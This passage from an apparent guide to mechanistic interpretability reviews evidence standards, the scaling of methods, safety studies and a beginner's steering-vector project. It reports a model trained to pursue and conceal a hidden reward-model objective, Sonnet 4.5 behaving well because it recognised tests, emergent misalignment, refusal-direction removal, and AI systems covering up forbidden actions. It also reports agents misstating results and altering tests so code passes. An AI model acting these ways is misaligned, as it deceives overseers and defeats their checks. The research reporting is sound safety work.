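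Researchers still have to interpret these numbers. Because of the backup heads, GPT-2 small's three main name movers would have a necessity score of only about 0.05. Specificity depends on which control behaviours the researcher includes, and a short list can make almost anything look specific.

Barez and colleagues recommend choosing the behaviour and the baselines first, varying seeds and settings, and reporting all five dimensions, including the unfavourable results. They acknowledge that their measures aren't the only reasonable ones, that thresholds for success may be arbitrary, and that studies with human participants are expensive. A learner with one small model probably can't do all of this. The amount of evidence needed also depends on the claim:

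| Claim | Evidence it requires | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Information is present in the activations | A simple probe succeeds on held-out data from more than one source and clearly beats probes on random labels and an untrained model | Readable top-activating examples from one collection of text |
| A component or direction matters for a behaviour | Interventions with realistic replacement values change the behaviour on held-out prompts, more than random components or directions do. For a direction, the effect survives removing its disconnected part, and patching the whole component agrees | A successful probe, a high attribution score or a successful edit |
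| This is the algorithm the model uses | All the evidence for the components, plus tests of what each one computes and passes on. The account predicts the results of new interventions and some of the model's errors, and beats specific rival explanations under more than one kind of ablation | A high faithfulness score for one circuit under one ablation |

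## Do the methods carry over to large models and to safety work?

A method carries over from a small model to a large one if it still produces explanations that pass testing, while a circuit carries over if the large model solves the task by the same mechanism. Either can happen without the other. For example, activation patching works on any transformer whose activations a researcher can edit, but the name movers in GPT-2 small are specific attention heads in that model. A larger model might use other heads for the same job or choose the name in some other way.

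For a learner, it matters more that the methods carry over than that the circuits do, because the time spent on GPT-2 small is then worthwhile even if none of its circuits recur in large models. If the circuits carry over too, results from small models are evidence about large ones.

### Induction heads in a model with 13 billion parameters

Induction heads are the clearest case of a mechanism that recurs across model sizes. Olsson and colleagues also found heads that continued repeated sequences of random tokens in the largest model they studied, which had 13 billion parameters, about 100 times as many as GPT-2 small. The in-context learning score settled at about the same level in small and large models.

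Some heads in the large model did more than copy. When the team gave the model the same sentence in English, French and German, one head attended from a word to the token after the corresponding word in another language. Another test used pairs of words, such as a month and an animal or a colour and a fruit, each followed by a number that depended on the kind of pair. A head attended to the numbers after earlier pairs of the same kind, even when the words were different.

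This is still roughly what an induction head does, if the earlier text only has to be similar to the current text. Someone who knew the two-layer circuit would recognise the pattern, but probably wouldn't have predicted the translation. The researchers identified these heads by their behaviour, so the looser matching could depend on quite different weights.

### The same tasks in small and large Pythia models

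In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Curt Tigges and colleagues compared whole circuits in Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They followed the circuits for simple tasks, including the name-completion and greater-than tasks studied in GPT-2 small, through 300 billion tokens of training.

Models of different sizes learned each task after a similar number of training tokens, and the types of attention head that the task requires also appeared at similar points. Individual heads sometimes changed roles during training. For example, a head that copied names at one checkpoint might do so less at a later one while another head took over, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. The algorithms and the types of component could also recur across model sizes.

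The attention head numbers in a published circuit are the part least likely to carry over, even to a later checkpoint of the same model. To find name mover heads in a new model, a researcher should repeat the tests that define them, such as checking whether attending to a name raises that name's logit.

The Pythia models were a favourable case for this kind of transfer. They share an architecture and were trained on the same data in the same order, so some agreement between them is unsurprising. Small models can also do all the tasks tested, so it is unclear how well the transfer works for abilities that only larger models have.

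### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Tom Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind tried the standard methods on Chinchilla, a much larger model with 70 billion parameters. They gave it multiple-choice questions with answers labelled A to D. The model has to work out which answer is right and then output its letter, and the researchers concentrated on the second step.

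Direct logit attribution, attention patterns and activation patching all worked on Chinchilla, which has 5,120 attention heads. The team used them to find a small set of heads and MLPs that write the answer. These included "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right answer and copy it.

The team then asked what these heads look for. The researchers discarded everything in a head's query $q$ and keys $k_i$ except a few directions, which amounts to replacing its raw attention score for label $i$ with

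$$(Pq) \cdot (Pk_i)$$

where $P$ is the projection onto those directions. They compressed the values in the same way. On ordinary questions, the heads worked as well as before. The remaining directions partly represented an item's place in a list. If the third answer is right, for example, the query carries something like "third item" and matches the key at C.

This explanation accounted for only part of what the heads did when the team replaced A to D with random letters, whereas a full explanation would work for any letters. The heads may also use the identity of the familiar letters.

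Hendrycks and Hiscott cite this study as a failure of the field. The methods ran on a model 500 times the size of GPT-2 small and found the relevant components, but the explanation failed. This result is more encouraging for someone learning the methods than for a safety researcher, who needs an explanation that still holds when the prompt changes.

### Attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents and used it to trace how the model answered particular prompts.

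The model used two parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One estimated the sum, and the other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its description didn't match the graph. It described the method taught in schools, adding the last digits and carrying the 1.

In another case, the model had to write a second line to rhyme with "grab it". Latents for "rabbit" were active before it had written any of that line. When the researchers suppressed these latents, the line ended with a different rhyming word, so the model had apparently planned the ending.

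When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku identifies Texas as an intermediate step, as Gemma 2 2B does. In this example, the same method finds broadly the same mechanism in a small open model and a commercial one. Other results change with model size. Anthropic found that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as large in Haiku as in a smaller model, so someone studying translation only in the smaller model would have underestimated the overlap in Haiku.

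The team estimated that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Even in those cases, each graph covers only part of the computation. Anthropic also said that a person needed several hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words. A coding agent's transcript can run to many thousands of words, which is too long for anyone to analyse this way by hand.

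The failures probably aren't spread evenly across prompts. A prompt that combines several mechanisms or depends on an unusual attention pattern is harder to trace, and dangerous behaviour may well involve such prompts. If so, the method would succeed less than a quarter of the time on the cases that matter most for safety.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, strategies that worked on artificially simple models failed on real language models. This criticism is fair when applied to claims of having explained a whole model, but it is too strong for the methods in general. Researchers can still use patching and attribution to find important components in large models, though the resulting explanations cover less of what the model does than they do in small models.

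### A hidden objective and four teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model a secret objective and asked other researchers to find it. This test is more relevant to safety than tracing how a model connects Dallas to Austin, which doesn't make the model safer.

The objective concerned reward models, networks that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers invented biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and wrote documents claiming that reward models have them. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on these documents, rewarded it for exploiting some of the biases, and trained it not to admit what it was doing.

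The resulting model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. It also exploited biases that were described in its training text but that it had never been rewarded for exploiting. This is why the researchers describe it as having an objective, to score well with reward models, rather than just a collection of odd habits.

Four teams then had three days to investigate. They knew that something was wrong with the model but not what. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not find it. The successful teams used several methods, including conversations with the model, searches of the training data and sparse autoencoders. With an autoencoder, an auditor can list the latents that are active just before the model answers an ordinary question, then read the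 training documents that activate them most.

This result can't show how much the interpretability tools contributed, although people often cite it in favour of interpretability. The fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights, and the data contained documents that described the invented biases outright. Four teams is also a very small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would be a one in four chance that it was the team without access.

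Real cases may also be harder, because if a model picked up an objective like this from the rewards alone, there would be no documents about it to find. Still, the auditors didn't know the answer in advance and could have been wrong, a standard that few interpretability experiments meet.

### When Sonnet 4.5 recognised the tests

Anthropic encountered a related problem in a real model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass.

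Anthropic's researchers responded by subtracting a steering vector for test awareness from the model's activations, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this vector, which the researchers made from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

The 8% is uncertain. Nanda, Engels and colleagues say a core difficulty is verifying that a change in behaviour comes from reduced awareness and not from a side effect of the intervention. The controls in the Opus 4.8 experiment suggest that some of the 8% may come from disturbing the model, and the true rate of misbehaviour in unrecognised situations could be higher or lower. But the 0% was clearly misleading, and the intervention gave Anthropic a reason to distrust it before release.

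Techniques like these have since become common in Anthropic's system cards. According to Astral Codex Ten, Benjamin Sturgeon based a breakdown of the field's concepts on the card for Claude Mythos Preview. The most useful techniques tend to be simple. Probes and steering vectors made from a few prompts have done better in safety work than much more elaborate tools, although Astral Codex Ten calls the linear probe "the dumbest possible technique". A learner can practise using probes and steering vectors on a small chat model.

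### Emergent misalignment in small models

Small models can also show some of the behaviour that worries safety researchers. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned large chat models to write insecure code and not tell the user it was insecure. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, saying for example that AI should enslave humans. This effect, called emergent misalignment, surprised most experts. The smallest model in which researchers had studied the effect had 32 billion parameters, and a third of its answers were incoherent.

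To make the effect easier to study, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned, and 99% were coherent. The effect appeared in three model families and in a model with only half a billion parameters, where it affected fewer than one answer in ten.

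The researchers could also produce it with a rank-1 adapter, a tiny change to a single weight matrix. The adapter has the same form as the edits that rewrite a fact in GPT-2 XL, so it adds one fixed vector at a strength that varies by token. Someone studying the change has one direction to interpret and one number per token to plot, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes millions of weights.

In a companion paper, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) used nine such adapters on a 14-billion-parameter model. By their analysis, six contributed to misalignment in general and two only to bad medical advice. They also computed a difference-of-means direction for misalignment in one fine-tuned model. When they removed that direction from other versions, trained on different data and with larger adapters, those versions also gave far fewer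 harmful answers.

All these versions started from the same base model, so the result isn't evidence that a direction from a small model works in a larger one. Such a transfer is rarely possible, because models of different widths have activation spaces with different dimensions. The procedure for finding the direction does carry over. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) supports this for another safety behaviour. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues computed a separate refusal direction for each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing that direction mostly stopped each model from refusing harmful requests.

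Emergent misalignment is a safety question that a learner can study on one graphics processor. The behaviour is still partly planted, because the researchers trained the model to give bad advice, but the harmful answers on other topics came from how the model generalised.

### DeepMind's turn to practical problems

Drawing on cases like Sonnet 4.5, Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that over the past year their team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. They now work directly on problems they expect to matter for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They call this approach pragmatic interpretability.

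One reason was disappointment that ambitious goals still seemed far out of reach, because of superposition, self-repair and the reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders. Most existing techniques also struggle with the behaviour that now matters most, that of large models working through long tasks in complicated environments. The other reason was that recent models do things worth explaining, such as recognising tests and exploiting flaws in their reward.

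Under the new approach, a project starts with a long-term aim and a proxy task, which is a measurable task on today's models that indicates progress towards that aim. If the aim is to stop future models from behaving differently when they are tested, the proxy task could be to suppress a current model's awareness that it is being tested. Researchers try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, reading the chain of thought, probing and steering, and design new ones only if those fail. Researchers may explore without a proxy task, but the team tries to limit this to two weeks.

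The team's work on sparse autoencoders shows why they want this discipline. For much of 2024, they measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could copy activations with a given number of active latents. The scores improved, but nobody knew what score would be good enough or what an autoencoder with that score could do. Nanda, Engels and colleagues write that they learned far more once they tested autoencoders on practical tasks, where linear probes often did better.

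A proxy task can be broad. One of their examples is the auditing game, which nobody can win without learning something about the model. Another is predicting the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model from behaving deceptively. They also warn that people can optimise a proxy until it no longer measures what it was meant to measure. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a benchmark but miss real deception.

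The team take this approach partly because they want their work to pay off within about ten years, and they give particular weight to the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five years. They see reverse-engineering as one bet among several and think an additional researcher would probably do more good elsewhere, but they don't say it should stop.

One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that important discoveries rarely come from this kind of planning. The reader argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have achieved less if they had considered only plans they expected to work within ten years. Another reader replied that most progress comes from small improvements, which can also substantially reduce the risks from AI. Neither argument is conclusive. Historical accounts focus on the curious researchers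 who succeeded, so they give little indication of how many others spent their careers on ideas that led nowhere.

### Anthropic's revised priorities

A year later, Anthropic moved in a similar direction. For most of its history, its interpretability team had mainly tried to fully understand neural networks by splitting them into readable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team now gives more weight to work that should help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

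The team wants monitors that read activations directly, partly because written reasoning may become less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and Lindsey also cites OpenAI's findings about Astra.

The other motive is to investigate incidents of misbehaviour. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. To explain such an incident, investigators need to know what the model represented when it acted and which details of the situation influenced it. Investigators often can't learn this from a transcript alone, for the same reason that a transcript couldn't be used to distinguish good behaviour from test awareness in Sonnet 4.5.

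Anthropic's team still does basic research on how models think and how they generalise from training. It used to concentrate on decomposing everything into small components, but now studies models at more than one level of detail. This is a smaller change than DeepMind's, though both teams now judge much of their work by whether it helps with a present problem.

### The case for full understanding

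Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on models with sparse weights, disagrees with reports that ambitious interpretability is dead. In his opinion piece *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he likens the pragmatic approach to using print statements to debug a program. Each statement reveals a little, and the programmer pieces together a picture that may be wrong. He likens ambitious interpretability to using a debugger, which shows the program's state directly and often reveals several mistaken assumptions at once.

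Gao also argues that if a safety technique works and nobody knows why, nobody can tell when it will stop working. AGI will probably look very different from current models, so he wants knowledge that still applies when the details change. The steering vector in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment worked on that model, but its success gives little indication of whether a similar vector will work on the next one.

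Gao also disputes that the ambitious programme lacks feedback. The heads in GPT-2 small's circuit for choosing a name have 1,664 dimensions in all. He reports that circuits in his team's sparse models explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen attention dimensions and neurons. His team's test was also slightly stricter, because it replaced everything outside the circuit with averages over all the training text, not just over similar sentences.

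The comparison makes the newer work look better than it should, as Gao partly acknowledges, because his team trained new models to be readable, while Wang and colleagues explained an existing model. Nanda, Engels and colleagues see no sign that such training will become cheap enough for the leading models. Gao argues that it doesn't have to, because a fully understood model the size of GPT-1, the predecessor of GPT-2, could reveal recurring patterns that make the next size up easier to explain.

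Gao admits that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests of success that researchers can devise, so they use weaker ones. He takes this as a sign that there is plenty of measurable progress to make, though it is just as much a sign that full understanding is far away. *AlgZoo*, a post from January 2026, offers researchers a set of uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each, about a hundred-thousandth the size of GPT-2 small.

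Like Hendrycks and Hiscott, a reader of Gao's essay thought that a large model contains too much detail for any person to hold in mind. The reader argued that answering one question at a time doesn't avoid this problem, because a complete answer would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that would change the answer. If Gao would settle for answers that are only more reliable than other methods provide, the reader saw little reason to call the project ambitious rather than pragmatic.

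Another reader made what may be the best argument for continuing. When developers use an internal signal to correct a model, they create pressure for the model to keep its bad behaviour and lose the signal. A simple probe could then stop working without anyone noticing. Someone who understood the mechanism would have a better chance of seeing what had changed and fixing the cause. The argument depends on understanding a mechanism well enough in time, which nobody has yet done for a dangerous behaviour in a leading model.

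The two sides disagree more about how much time researchers have before AGI than about what has been achieved. Someone who expects AGI within five years has good reason to prefer probes and steering vectors that work now. Someone who expects it in twenty years, or who expects AI systems to do much of the analysis, can put more effort into full explanations. The choice is less pressing for a learner, because both kinds of work use probes, patching and careful controls.

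### Does understanding make models safer?

Barez and colleagues built their survey around this question and consider it largely untested. They say it isn't clear that current methods are suitable or sufficient for failures that behavioural tests handle badly, such as deception. Some of the risks they list come from interpretability itself. A partial explanation can give developers false confidence, a safeguard can fail once the model is in use, and attackers can exploit published research. For example, anyone with the weights of an open chat model can remove its refusal direction.

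People on both sides of the strategic dispute have acknowledged that much work remains. Lindsey, Nanda and Conmy all co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which argued that the field has to improve its methods and work out how to apply them to particular goals.

A direct test would resemble the auditing game with a better control. Many teams would examine models with different planted problems. All would have the same training data, time and freedom to question the model, but only half would have tools for reading and changing activations. If the teams with tools found more problems, or found them sooner, the difference would measure what interpretability adds. This experiment would be expensive with commercial models, but a smaller version would be affordable with fine-tuned open models of a few billion parameters.

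## How should a first hands-on project be run?

A first project should be small enough to finish within a week and simple enough for the learner to check every step. Using a steering vector to make GPT-2 small write more cheerful text meets both conditions. It needs no training and little computing power, but it involves the same steps as many larger studies: collecting activations, changing them during a run, and comparing the effect with controls.

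### What to learn first, and for how long

A learner needs to be comfortable with vectors, matrices and dot products, and to know some Python and PyTorch, a library for neural networks. It also helps to have coded a small transformer from scratch, because someone who has written the line that adds a layer's output to the residual stream will know where to intervene on it.

Neel Nanda's 2025 guide for newcomers divides the learning process into three stages. Learners first spend at most a month, or about 200 working hours, on the basics. They then spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects that take one to five days each. After that, they work in sprints of one to two weeks and drop the project after each sprint unless it is going very well.

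Nanda calls four techniques essential: activation patching, linear probes, using a ready-made sparse autoencoder, and finding the text that most activates a neuron or direction. A learner should be able to code each of them for a model like GPT-2 small, with help if necessary. He lists steering vectors and direct logit attribution as useful extras.

Nanda sets the one-month limit because many newcomers spend far longer reading papers before they run anything. An experiment shows within minutes whether the code works, but learning to choose good research questions takes months, so he suggests borrowing the first few from published papers. His timetable is the advice of an experienced mentor, and he doesn't compare it with other ways of learning. Someone with only evenings free can follow the same order more slowly.

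### The ARENA exercises

The most complete set of free exercises comes from ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, a bootcamp that publishes its whole curriculum. Kaieda (2026), in *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, lists 12 exercise sets in the interpretability chapter as of August 2026. A short route to the steering project goes through three of them:

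- 1.1, building a transformer from scratch
- 1.2, an introduction to interpretability tools and induction heads
- 1.3.2, function vectors and model steering

Sets 1.3.1 (linear probes), 1.3.3 (sparse autoencoders) and 1.4.1 (the name-completion circuit) are good next steps. ARENA has renumbered some sets since Nanda wrote his guide, so searching by title is safer. *New ARENA material*, an announcement from early 2026, recommends only set 1.1 as preparation for all the newer sets, though 1.2 is also useful for some. The newer sets cover topics such as attribution graphs and emergent misalignment, and take one or two days each.

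Kaieda found that the shapes of tensors, which are arrays of numbers with several axes, caused more problems than the mathematics. For example, a tensor might hold the activations for 32 prompts of 20 tokens, with 768 numbers per token. Averaging over the token axis gives one vector per prompt, while averaging over the prompt axis gives one vector per position. Neither raises an error, so printing the shape after every step is worthwhile.

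The exercises run in Google Colab, a service for running Python in a web browser, so a learner can start without installing anything. Barez and colleagues have also released notebooks that reproduce key findings from the methods in their survey.

### TransformerLens or nnsight?

TransformerLens and nnsight are free Python libraries for reading and changing a model's activations. TransformerLens gives the same names to the same parts of different models, so code written for one model needs few changes for another. With nnsight, a researcher writes ordinary Python that runs in the middle of the model's computation. It works with any PyTorch network, but it uses the names in each model's own code, such as `transformer.h` for the layers in GPT-2 and `model.layers` in Llama.

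| | TransformerLens | nnsight |
|---|---|---|
| Most useful for | Detailed experiments on small language models, and comparing several models | Large models and unusual architectures |
| The stream after six layers of GPT-2 small | `blocks.6.hook_in` | `transformer.h[5].output` |
| Models too big for the learner's computer | The learner has to rent hardware | Remote runs on some models |
| Recent version | 3.0 in April 2026, followed by 3.1.0 | 0.8.4 in November 2026 |

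The remote runs use the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service that lets users share graphics processors and preloaded models, according to *NNsight and NDIF*. The version number 3.1.0 comes from a third-party listing, depscope's *transformer-lens*, and there may be a newer release.

Version 3.0 of TransformerLens changed enough to confuse anyone following an older tutorial. Larson (2026) explains in *TransformerLens 3.0* that the library used to reimplement every model, which was slow work and caused bugs. It now wraps the original code from Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, and supports 48 architectures. Tutorials that load a model with `HookedTransformer` still work, but TransformerLens' *Model Tables* says the next major version will remove it, so new code should use `TransformerBridge`.

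The old loader also adjusted the weights by default, for instance by centring what each component writes to the stream. The new one does this only if the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. The adjustments change the model's activations but not its probabilities, so a learner's activations may differ from a tutorial's even if the learner has made no mistake. But a sparse autoencoder trained on adjusted activations can fail on unadjusted ones.

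For this project, either library will do, and the better choice is the one the learner's course uses.

### How much memory it takes

At 32-bit precision, or four bytes per number, the weights of GPT-2 small take up only about 0.5 GB, but stored activations can take far more. The residual stream has 13 states per token, one before the first layer and one after each of the 12 layers. For 1,000 prompts of 50 tokens, storing all of them takes

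$$1{,}000 \times 50 \times 13 \times 768 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 2.0 \text{ GB}$$

The same calculation for other activations shows what to avoid storing:

| Stored for 50,000 tokens | Numbers per token | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at one layer | 768 | 0.15 GB |
| Residual stream, all 13 states | 9,984 | 2.0 GB |
| All MLP neurons | 36,864 | 7.4 GB |
| Logits | 50,257 | 10.1 GB |

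The logits take the most space, although most experiments need them only at the last position. A learner whose computer runs out of memory can usually fix this by saving less or by processing the prompts in small batches. The steering project needs only two averages of 768 numbers each, or about 6 KB. A model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 GB for its weights alone, even at two bytes each.

### A happiness vector, step by step

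Nanda's guide suggests this project as an exercise. The version below adds a separate set of test prompts.

1. Ask a language model to write 32 happy and 32 sad prompts in matched pairs. For example, "The vet called, and our dog is going to recover" goes with "The vet called, and our dog is not going to recover". If the happy prompts were all about weddings and the sad ones about hospitals, the vector would partly represent the topic.
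2. Run GPT-2 small on each prompt and save the residual stream after the sixth layer. Leave out the first position, where activations are often unusually large, and average the rest to get one vector per prompt.
3. Average the 32 happy vectors, average the 32 sad ones, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is the steering vector $s$.
4. Write 40 neutral openings that don't resemble the 64 prompts, such as "On Tuesday afternoon, my neighbour". Use 20 to choose the strength and keep the other 20 for the final test.
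5. Let the model continue each opening while adding $\alpha s$ to the stream after the sixth layer. Generate five continuations per opening, because the model picks its words partly at random.
6. Ask another language model to rate each continuation from 1 to 7 for happiness and, in a separate request, for fluency. Shuffle the texts and don't tell the judge which ones come from the steered model.

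The strength $\alpha$ has no natural unit, so it helps to compare the added vector's length with the stream's. If $s$ has length 10 and the stream typically has length 100 (invented figures), $\alpha = 2$ adds a vector 20% as long as the stream, and $\alpha = 8$ adds one 80% as long. A learner could try 1, 2, 4 and 8, plus −4, which should make the text sadder.

Two quick checks catch many bugs. With $\alpha = 0$ and the same random seed, the model should write exactly the same text as without steering. With $\alpha = 1{,}000$, it should write nonsense. If the text stays normal, the code isn't changing the model.

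### Controls that turn the result into evidence

A higher happiness score could have several causes besides the direction of the vector, so the project needs a comparison for each.

The first control is a random vector, made by drawing 768 numbers from a normal distribution and rescaling the vector to the length of $s$. One isn't enough, because it could change the score by chance. With 19, the happiness vector would have only a 1 in 20 chance of scoring highest if it were no different from the others. A harder control is made by randomly splitting the 64 prompts into two mixed groups, subtracting one group's average activation from the other's, and rescaling the result. This vector comes from real activations but shouldn't represent happiness.

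The fluency rating shows whether steering has damaged the text. A model that repeats "wonderful wonderful wonderful" might still get a high happiness score. The learner should also rate about 50 texts without seeing the judge's ratings, then compare the two sets of ratings.

The last comparison is with plain prompting. GPT-2 small doesn't reliably follow instructions such as "write happily", but a cheerful sentence before the opening can have the same effect. The learner should remove that sentence before sending the text to the judge, so that the prompt isn't rated too. This baseline tests whether steering is useful, but a vector can have a real effect even if prompting works better.

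The final test then has 22 conditions: no steering, the happiness vector, the prompt and 19 random vectors. Each condition produces five continuations of each of 20 openings, for a total of 2,200 short texts.

### What each result would mean

In an invented example, the average happiness score is 3.8 without steering and 5.0 with it, while the random vectors give scores between 3.5 and 4.1. Steering lowers fluency slightly, from 4.9 to 4.6. Prompting gives a happiness score of 5.3.

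To estimate the uncertainty in the gain of 1.2, the learner should first average the five continuations of each opening, which aren't independent because they share a subject. If the gains for the 20 openings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error is $1.5/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.34$, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.9. The learner could then claim that adding this direction makes GPT-2 small write happier text on openings of this kind. The experiment wouldn't show that the model uses the direction when it writes happy text without this addition. For anyone who only wants cheerful text, the prompt is the better choice.

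Other results call for other conclusions:

| Result | Likely meaning | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors raise happiness just as much | The score responds to any disturbance, or the judge is unreliable | Read the texts and compare the judge's ratings with a person's |
| Happiness rises only when fluency collapses | The model is repeating cheerful words | Try lower strengths or another layer |
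| Steering works on openings similar to the 64 prompts but not on others | The vector represents a topic or style | Write more varied pairs |
| Both positive and negative strengths raise happiness | The effect doesn't depend on the direction | Treat it as a failed test of the vector |
| Nothing changes at any reasonable strength | The code has a bug, or this layer or vector is a poor choice | Repeat the check with $\alpha = 1{,}000$, then try other layers |

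A failure at one layer doesn't show that GPT-2 small has no representation of happiness. The failure is still worth recording, along with the strengths and layers the learner tried.

### Errors that look like results

Many early mistakes happen before the model runs. GPT-2's word tokens usually include the space before the word, so a prompt that ends with a space leaves a stray space token. This is rare in ordinary text and can make the continuation odd. When prompts in a batch differ in length, the software fills the shorter ones with padding tokens, which the learner has to leave out of the averages.

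Some software also adds a special start token. TransformerLens often does, which moves every word one position along. The default depends on the model, and release notes copied in Safety's *Transformer-lens* show that the developers switched it off for the Bloom family. In the example on the nnsight project page, GPT-2 processes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" as ten positions, one for each token in the sentence, with no start token. Printing the list of tokens before each new experiment is the easiest way to catch all these errors.

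Chat models add another difficulty because they expect special markers around each message. According to Nanda, the wrong format may make a model perform only slightly worse, so the learner may not notice that the results are corrupted. GPT-2 small has no chat format, which is one reason to start with it.

Another easy mistake is to add the vector only once. The model runs again for each new token it generates, so the code has to add the vector on every run. If the code adds it only on the first run, it steers the start of the output but not the rest.

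The learner should also check that the model does what the project is meant to explain. In the examples on nnsight's page, GPT-2 continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "the middle of", but its top prediction after "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" is " Paris". Someone who tested only the first wording might conclude that the model can't name the city.

The most cheerful continuation out of a hundred will look impressive even if the vector has no effect. A fairer report shows the average scores and ten randomly chosen continuations, including any bad ones.

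### What coding agents can do

A coding agent such as Claude Code can write most of this project's code in minutes. nnsight's developers publish instruction files that keep Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex up to date on the library. Kaieda worked through ARENA with Claude Code, asking it questions and setting up extra experiments when the exercises didn't explain enough.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* studied an agent that plans its own experiments and refines its explanation over many steps, using six circuit-analysis tasks from earlier papers. Since an agent may recall a published circuit instead of finding it through experiments, a learner can make the test harder by changing the task or the model, so that the published answer may no longer be right.

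An agent's summary can contradict its own numbers. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) used an automated evaluator to rerun research agents' code and check their claims. On the name-completion task, one agent concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" its account, although it had measured the circuit's performance at −4.2%. The paper suggests that the agent may have remembered the published result. On another task, an agent reported a correlation of 0.66, but the evaluator got 0.72 in all three reruns. Code that failed to run was also common.

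According to *New ARENA material*, agents are good at writing a first version of an experiment and its tests, but when asked to keep improving it, they may change the tests so that the code passes. In the steering project, an agent could rewrite the judge's instructions or drop openings on which the vector fails. To prevent this, the learner can keep the judge's instructions and the 20 final openings in files that the agent can't edit.

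The learner still needs to read the few lines of code that collect and add the vector, run the checks at $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 1{,}000$, recalculate one average independently, and read a random sample of the texts. For a result worth publishing, Nanda recommends rewriting the key experiments by hand.

There is less agreement on how much code to write by hand while learning. In 2025, Nanda advised learners not to copy code from a language model into their ARENA exercises. By 2026, *New ARENA material* leaned towards more people using models to move faster and doing by hand only the exercises that seem worthwhile. For this project, a sensible compromise is to write the intervention by hand and let the agent handle the plots, files and requests to the judge.

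### Choosing the second project

Nanda suggests spending at least an hour after each small project reviewing what worked, what failed and what to do differently. A natural second project is to repeat the refusal-direction study on a small chat model that the original paper didn't cover, since the learner can reuse the paper's prompts. Another is to look for the secret word in a model trained to hide one, since the learner can check the answer at the end.

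A first project does not have to be original. Nanda tells beginners not to worry about novelty in their practice projects, although he thinks that finding one more circuit or slightly improving sparse autoencoders is no longer enough for a valuable new contribution. ARENA's exercise set on emergent misalignment is good preparation for further steering work, because in one exercise the learner has to find out why a steering experiment failed.
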